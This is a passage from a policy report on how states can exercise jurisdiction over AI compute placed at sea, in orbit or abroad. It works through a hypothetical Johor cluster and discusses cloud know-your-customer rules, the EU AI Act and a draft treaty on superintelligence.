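HavenCo also fell out with Sealand's ruling family. In 2002 the family blocked a plan to stream films because it feared the United States would complain to Britain. That November, Sealand agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his computers. Roy Bates's son Michael disputes this and says that he too put a great deal into HavenCo for almost no return. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

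Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law. That fits the takeover, since Lackey had no independent court on Sealand where he could challenge it, but the shortage of customers had more to do with price and poor network connections. A modern operator could improve the connections more easily than it could put its customers beyond the reach of their home countries' courts.

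### Data centres on and under the water

Recent projects have stayed close to shore, where power, fibre and technicians are available. In February 2025 the Chinese company Highlander lowered a capsule with room for more than 400 servers to the seabed off Hainan. It also built a site with a planned capacity of 24 megawatts off Shanghai, which runs mainly on wind power. In Japan, a group including the shipping company NYK chose a floating platform at a Yokohama pier to test a small solar-powered data centre.

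Larger plans involve ships. In July 2025, the Japanese company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines agreed with Kinetics, a sister company of the Turkish powership operator Karpowership, to develop a data centre of up to 73 megawatts on a converted vessel. They plan to begin operations in 2027. In October 2025, Samsung Heavy Industries agreed to explore floating data centres with OpenAI.

| Project | Location | Whose law governs the site |
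|---|---|---|
| Highlander, Hainan and Shanghai | Seabed near the coast | China's |
| NYK group, Yokohama | Floating platform at a pier | Japan's |
| Nautilus, Stockton (opened 2021) | Barge in a California river port | US and California law |
| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics (planned) | Converted ship in port | The port state's, and the flag state's for the ship |

None of these sites avoids a coastal state's jurisdiction, and apparently nobody yet runs a large AI cluster on the high seas.

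### Jurisdiction in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, so a government has no jurisdiction over a satellite merely because it passes overhead. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which the "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise. Governments have no comparable general duty to supervise what their companies do on foreign-flagged ships.

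Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and anyone on board. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" can register the object, meaning a state that launches it, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states qualify, they must agree on which one registers it.

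A launch from Florida therefore always makes the United States a launching state. A satellite's owner cannot simply switch to Liberia's register later, as a ship's owner could, because Liberia had no part in the launch. Launching states also remain liable for damage, which gives them a reason to supervise. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after its nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris there in 1978.

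The International Space Station shows how several states can divide jurisdiction over one facility. Under a 1998 agreement, each partner registers the modules it provides and has jurisdiction over them, and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. An American astronaut in the Japanese module is therefore under US jurisdiction, while the module is under Japan's. For patent purposes, an invention made in a module counts as made in the country that registered the module. Governments that wanted to share an orbital AI cluster could divide jurisdiction over it by section in the same way.

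### When a launch counts as an export

US export regulations do not treat launching an item into space as an export. But sending a satellite to a launch site in another country is an export. So is transferring ownership, control or registration of a satellite from the United States to a national of an embargoed country such as China, even if the satellite is already in orbit.

This may leave a gap in the November 2026 rental rule. If a US company launched chips from Florida and rented them to a Chinese group, there might be no export for the rule to cover, just as there is none when chips stay in Virginia. BIS could argue that a group with exclusive use of a satellite has gained control of it, but that argument would be weak if many customers shared the satellite.

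### AI hardware in orbit at the end of 2026

Companies have put AI chips in orbit, but so far only on a very small scale. The US company Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a small language model. Starcloud raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion, but it may struggle to book launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites for the Three-Body Computing Constellation, with a reported total of 5 quadrillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, all 12 together are about as fast as one Nvidia B200 chip.

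The largest plan is SpaceX's Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites' use of radio, approved up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km. It had accepted the application for review less than ten months earlier (FCC, 2026). EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) describes the order as a partial approval and notes that it does not show that any Starmind satellite is operating. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and 500,000 by 2038. Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives November 2040 as the deadline for the full constellation.

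| Project | Licensing state | First launch | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | United States | November 2025 | One H100 on the first satellite |
| Three-Body (Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space) | China | May 2025 | 12 satellites at first, about 2,800 planned |
| Suncatcher (Google and Planet) | United States | Planned for early 2027 | Two test satellites |
| Starmind (SpaceX) | United States | Planned for 2027 | Up to one million satellites approved |

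Nvidia worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin system for orbit, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026). *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the new system, Kyber Galaxy, has 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors and is due to launch in 2027. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) notes that other companies' spacecraft might use it too. Even if each chip were only as fast as a B200, one system would have a TPP of about 2.6 million, and five would exceed the 12 million threshold in the rental rule.

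The full constellation is much less certain. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says that adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, its goal, would take thousands of launches annually, but US authorities have approved or cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 km, and nearly all the planned satellites would fly higher. Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, which estimate that computing in orbit would cost from about 1.5 times to more than three times as much as on land. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but SpaceX itself told investors that its orbital plans were unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report relayed by Via Satellite (2026).

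### Which states can still act

Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, writes that orbital data centres would "sidestep the physical and regulatory limitations of terrestrial facilities". They would avoid local planning rules and the electricity grid, but they would still be subject to regulation because the company running them would need people, permits and supplies on the ground.

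| What the site needs | Ship on the high seas | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and managers | Their home states | Their home states |
| Permission to operate | Flag state | States that license the launch and the radio links |
| Connection to customers | States where cables or satellite links come ashore | States that license the ground stations |
| Supplies and repairs | Ports that provide fuel, parts and crew | States that license replacement launches |
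| Advanced chips | United States, and states that make the chips | The same |
| Customers | Their home states | Their home states |

Governments have used these links before. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to supply offshore pirate radio stations or advertise on them, which cut off the stations' income without a naval operation. In the 1990s Sea Launch, a venture between Boeing and partners in Russia, Ukraine and Norway, prepared to launch rockets from a Liberian-flagged platform in the Pacific. US authorities still licensed the launches, and in 1998 Boeing paid a $10 million penalty over technical data passed to its foreign partners.

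A US company also remained subject to US regulation when it launched from another country. Swarm Technologies sent up four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket in January 2018, after the FCC had refused permission because it feared they would be hard to track. Later that year, Swarm agreed to pay the FCC $900,000.

An operator could still look for a lenient government. In 2021 Rwanda filed plans with the UN's telecommunications agency for more than 300,000 satellites, on behalf of a venture led by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. A small state might supervise an orbital AI company less closely than the FCC would, despite its duty of supervision under Article VI. But the company would need a rocket, and the few countries that can launch large payloads could set conditions on the launch.

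Physical enforcement is much harder in orbit, where inspectors cannot check serial numbers and police cannot remove chips. The registry state would have to order the operator to switch the machines off, and if the operator refused, it might have to take over the control centre on the ground. Smuggling, however, would be almost impossible once the chips were in orbit, because governments and amateurs track satellites. Remote access would remain a problem, and a regulator would have to check it through the operator's records.

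The FCC's known conditions for Starmind cover radio links, debris and deadlines. They do not restrict who may rent the computers or what renters may train on them. The United States could add such restrictions by statute, but it has not used its satellite licensing power to regulate AI.

### The Johor cluster on a ship

Suppose the Singapore company loaded its 2,000 B200s onto a Liberian-flagged ship. It would first need a Malaysian export permit, which Malaysia could refuse. While the ship was in port, Malaysia would keep nearly all the power it had over the building. If the ship left port and anchored in Malaysia's economic zone, Malaysia could argue that the ship had become an installation. Neighbouring states' zones cover most of the surrounding waters, so the ship would have to sail a long way to reach the high seas, probably around Sumatra into the Indian Ocean.

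On the high seas, only Liberia could normally send officers aboard the ship. Generating four megawatts would take roughly 7,000 tonnes of diesel a year, which the ship would have to collect in port or from another vessel. A modern satellite service could carry answers to customers much better than HavenCo's link could, but moving large training datasets would be slow. If the ship used SpaceX's Starlink, the United States could order SpaceX to cut off its service.

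US export law would apply less clearly to the ship than in Johor. The rental rule covers data centres "wherever located", so a supplier that knew about the Shenzhen group's planned use would need a licence to provide the chips. But if the group became a tenant only after the ship was at sea, BIS would have to explain why a change of user on the high seas counts as a transfer within a foreign country. It could avoid that argument by putting the owner on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, and the owner would then have trouble getting spare parts for the ship.

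### The Johor cluster in orbit

The same number of chips would fill about 28 Kyber Galaxy systems. If SpaceX launched them from Florida or Texas, the United States would be a launching state, license the launch and the radio links, and have jurisdiction over the company most likely to operate the satellites. Singapore could also be a launching state if it procured the launch, in which case the two governments would have to agree on which of them would register the satellites. The owner would need very reliable hardware, because no technician could replace a failed chip.

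Malaysia would lose nearly all its power over the cluster, though it would keep jurisdiction over any ground station or customers on its territory. The United States would gain power, although its rental rule might not apply to chips launched from its own soil. The Shenzhen group could try to avoid US control by using a Chinese rocket, but sending Nvidia's chips to a Chinese launch site would require a US export licence. If it also used Chinese chips, it could escape most US jurisdiction, and China would license and supervise the satellites.

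## Using these powers to enforce rules on frontier AI

States have mostly used their powers over foreign compute to keep chips away from particular users. BIS (2026) announced its November rental rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions, and did not mention safety tests. A safety rule would instead govern what developers do with chips they may lawfully use. It would apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which take the most computing power to train.

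Suppose a group of states agrees that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations without safety tests and strong protection against theft. The Johor tenant then starts such a run. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 2,000 B200s perform about 1.6 × 10²³ operations a day, so the run would pass the limit after about 64 days. (A leading model of 2026 would need a far larger cluster, perhaps at a site like the campus planned in Abu Dhabi, but the legal position would be similar.)

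| Aim | Whom a state can compel | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the run | Operator, through its home state or the host | Developers that own their chips or split a run between operators |
| Impose conditions | Developer, through its home state or the markets where it sells | Checking what happened inside the run |
| Stop the run | Operator, through its home state or the host | Copies of the model that the developer has already moved |

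### Cloud firms as record-keepers and verifiers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud firms a role like that of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The firms would protect customers' models from theft, record how much compute each large customer uses, verify what developers tell regulators, and cut off those that break the rules. The plan covers only customers large enough to develop or deploy frontier models.

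The record-keeping needs little new technology. The operator can get a rough ceiling on the size of any training run by multiplying the chips and hours on a customer's bill by the chips' speed and likely rate of use. Power use and network traffic can narrow the estimate, since chips that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare what they are running, and that the operator check the declarations with automated tools and look more closely at doubtful cases.

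A developer could evade this by training for a month with one operator, saving the model and continuing with another, so that neither sees a run above the limit. Bank customers similarly break up a large deposit to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to track the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total, and to share some information with one another. Such sharing could work between two US firms, but YTL in Johor would have no duty to take part unless Malaysia imposed one.

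The plan is weakest when the developer and the cloud firm are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, because both gain from hiding a violation. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for compute providers. But several leading developers are in this position, so the plan would give regulators better information about a foreign group that rents chips than about some of the companies most likely to train a dangerous model.

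Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their plan also covers little of the law that would apply across borders. They expect reports by US firms on foreign customers to cause the same kind of privacy disputes as earlier transfers of European data. As one remedy, they suggest that the firm report to the allied government of the customer's country, which would then share some of the information with the US government. They also propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, and a "club" whose members alone could buy the most advanced chips.

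FATF has no inspectors with a right to enter banks, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A similar list for compute could hurt a host that depends on data centre investment. But most governments at least profess to oppose money laundering, while some might deliberately offer AI companies lighter rules.

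### What governments adopted and what they dropped

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make US cloud firms report foreign customers that trained potentially dangerous models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that, according to BIS, would also have made the firms' foreign resellers identify their customers and let the department restrict malicious hackers' access to US cloud services.

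President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. In March, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed, and Commerce has apparently not finished it since. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that went further. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers able to train the biggest models and to be able to shut down their computing, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

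Export law has since brought back customer checks. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of certain chips to screen out unauthorised remote users, and the November rule gives data centres strong reasons to find out who owns their tenants. Cloud firms therefore now do part of what Heim and colleagues wanted, but for a different purpose. The Johor operator has to ask whether its tenant's parent is in Shenzhen, but not whether the tenant has tested its model for dangerous abilities. A Malaysian-owned laboratory could rent the same chips without facing either question under the rental rule.

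### Conditions that follow the model to market

An operator can see the size of a run much more easily than its content. Heim and colleagues found that a cloud firm cannot currently check which data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove this without revealing anything else, but it is still unproven in everyday use. For now, a state that wants to impose safety conditions has to compel the developer itself.

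Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the United States can do this because it has jurisdiction over many developers, while the European Union controls a market they want to sell in. The EU's AI Act therefore applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established and wherever it trained the model. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

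To sell its model in Germany, the Johor tenant would have to meet these duties even though no European company owned, ran or supplied the cluster. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw the model. The Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, but could still make it hard for European businesses to buy the model.

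The Act does much less about models that never reach the European market. It does not cover research, testing and development before a model's release, and it excludes military and national security uses. Its recitals also exempt a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose the Shenzhen group trained a model in Johor that was very good at breaking into computer networks, and used it only to test its own systems. The EU would have no claim under the Act, even though someone who stole a copy of the model could use it to attack European hospitals.

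Developers can also choose to stay out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its image-processing models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Rules that apply to the developer itself can close part of this gap. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But California can enforce that law far more easily against a company in San Francisco than against one in Shenzhen.

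### Stopping a run

The US operator could lock the Johor tenant out within hours, but Washington would need legal authority to order the lockout. Heim and colleagues found no explicit US power to make a cloud firm stop a foreign customer's training because the model might later prove dangerous. The proposed cloud rule would have applied only to foreign customers or countries with a record of malicious hacking. Sanctions could have the same effect as a stop order, but the main sanctions statute requires the president to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat. If Malaysia passed a law on dangerous training runs, it could itself order the operator to stop.

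Switching off the chips would not delete the model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in about 27 minutes. The extra data needed to resume training might be several times as large, but copying it would still take only a few hours. A developer that expected a stop order would probably save copies elsewhere every day, so the order would end the run only if no other operator would rent the developer enough chips. A single state, even the United States, can rarely ensure that.

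### Non-member clusters in a draft treaty

A treaty could bind many hosts and operators at once. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It creates no inspectors and sets no limits on training.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much stricter text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Members would also have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it under monitoring within 120 days. A single server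 with eight B200s would exceed that threshold.

| Rule | Operations | Time on the Johor cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 10²² | About 1.5 hours |
| MIRI draft: prohibition | 10²⁴ | 6.4 days |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 64 days |
| US reporting plan of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 21 months |

The draft's limits are low partly because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in about two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce what takes 10²⁵ today, and smaller clusters would matter more. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This is a much heavier burden than chip monitoring, and inspectors would find compliance harder to verify.

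States outside the agreement would need special authorisation to buy AI chips from members. Their companies could still rent chips inside member states, where monitors could see how they used them, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too. If a non-member tried to develop superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber operations, seizure of the chips or military strikes.

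The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence under article 51 of the UN Charter, which is a weak legal basis. The article refers to an armed attack, and even states that accept force against an imminent attack would find it hard to classify a training run as one. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedent, but such strikes are better evidence of what states do than of what the law allows. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Members of the agreement could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of a country that never joined. The Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto that.

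Taiwan offers a more peaceful model. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories. A host such as Malaysia could also admit inspectors without joining the full agreement.

### Clusters that members own abroad, and refused inspections

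Members would have to declare clusters "within their jurisdiction", a phrase the draft does not define. Suppose the United States and Singapore joined and Malaysia did not. Either government could read the duty as covering the Johor cluster, because of its power over the operator's parent or the servers' owner. It could also say that the duty applied only to clusters on its own soil. Even if both governments accepted the duty, they could not promise inspectors access to a building in Malaysia, and they would need a Malaysian export permit to bring the chips home.

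The draft's research rules deal with divided control more carefully. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires a worker in a second to operate chips in a third, and they make each member country responsible for stopping its part of the work. That succeeds only if all three countries are members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has clearer wording. It requires members to apply their criminal law to prohibited acts their nationals commit anywhere. A similar clause would cover the Singapore owner's directors if they were Singaporean citizens, whether or not Malaysia joined.

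Member states would accept continuous monitoring at their declared sites, and operators would have to switch chips off if monitors could not be sure enough how they were being used. This rule is strong because a country that obstructed monitoring would lose the use of its chips. Suspected secret sites would be harder to inspect. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council had approved the visit by consensus. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China.

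If Malaysia joined and refused an inspection that Washington and Beijing both wanted, the council could call for sanctions or require Malaysia to give up hardware. If Washington suspected a site in China, Beijing could block the inspection in the council, so China would never have to refuse one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly compensates by having the two powers run their own intelligence efforts and by letting any member act on credible evidence without the council's prior approval. In a dispute between the two largest AI powers, enforcement would therefore depend on spying, pressure and possibly force.

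### Facilities that several states control

Joint control could make refusal less of a problem, because each government would have its own staff and records at the site. Scher and colleagues mention possible additions to their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or require several governments' approval for new chips to keep working. They could also put important clusters in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the hardware if one side left the agreement.

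Governments already share ownership of supercomputers. EuroHPC, an EU body with more than 30 participating states, owns LUMI, a machine in Finland with about 12,000 AMD chips suited to AI. The EU and the countries that helped pay for it share the computing time. But the members are friendly governments that want to do research, and none joined mainly to restrain the others.

Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment centrifuges together, and a committee of the three governments still supervises the resulting company, Urenco. Iran had a worse experience with Eurodif, an enrichment company in France in which it took an indirect 10% stake in the 1970s. After the 1979 revolution France, which controlled the plant, never delivered the enriched uranium that Iran expected. Iran's shares gave it only a financial claim,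 and the two countries argued over the money until 1991.

A US–Chinese cluster in Johor would carry the same risk, since Malaysia's police could still enter and its grid operator could cut the power. The two governments would want immunity for the site, and probably technical locks that required keys from both. They would also learn nothing from a joint facility about secret clusters elsewhere. It would be useful mainly for training that they wanted to allow under supervision.

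### What the 2026 talks settled

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

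An incident channel could help once one government knows that something has gone wrong, but it gives neither side a right to inspect a data centre. The two governments have also not announced a limit on training runs or a rule for clusters in third countries such as Malaysia.

### Whether control of foreign chips wins cooperation or loses it

Critics of unilateral controls fear that the controls will make rules on frontier AI harder to enforce. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment written before the November rule, argues that customer checks are expensive for data centre owners and lose them business, so some may switch to Chinese chips, and that host governments will resent US power over buildings on their soil. Egan warned in 2025 that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply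 chains. A country that no longer needed American chips would have much less reason to admit American inspectors.

Supporters reply that access to chips is the main thing Washington can offer in return for cooperation. Threats to withhold access worked with China's audit firms and probably with BIS's end-use checks in China. Tan also reports that the United States secured continued supplies of Chinese rare earths partly by suspending its ownership rule for exports.

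Some evidence suggests that controls drive customers away, but their effect is hard to separate from other causes. Tan notes that Beijing increasingly requires its technology companies to use Chinese chips and responded coolly to offers of Nvidia's H200. But China set up its main state chip fund in 2014, years before the US controls on AI chips, so it would probably have pursued independence anyway. Hosts in Southeast Asia cannot switch to Chinese chips quickly, because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export. The US threat is therefore strongest now and will probably weaken as Chinese production grows.

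BIS imposed the ownership rule, suspended it in return for a concession and can restore it, which suggests that Washington can use cloud controls more than once, contrary to Tan's view. But China's retaliation hurt the US, and the concession concerned minerals rather than AI safety. No government is publicly known to have let foreign inspectors examine a training run in exchange for chips. With China, inspections would also have to be mutual, because Beijing would be unlikely to open its data centres unless Washington opened its own.

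The conflict between control and information may be easier to reduce. Tan points out that US intelligence agencies can learn about Chinese developers by compelling American cloud firms to hand over foreigners' data. If those firms have to turn Chinese customers away, some of those customers will move to operators that the US cannot compel, and the US will know less about their training runs. The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by letting outsiders keep renting chips under monitoring. BIS could use its rental licences similarly, approving large Chinese tenants on condition that the operator keeps usage records and the tenant reports its largest runs.
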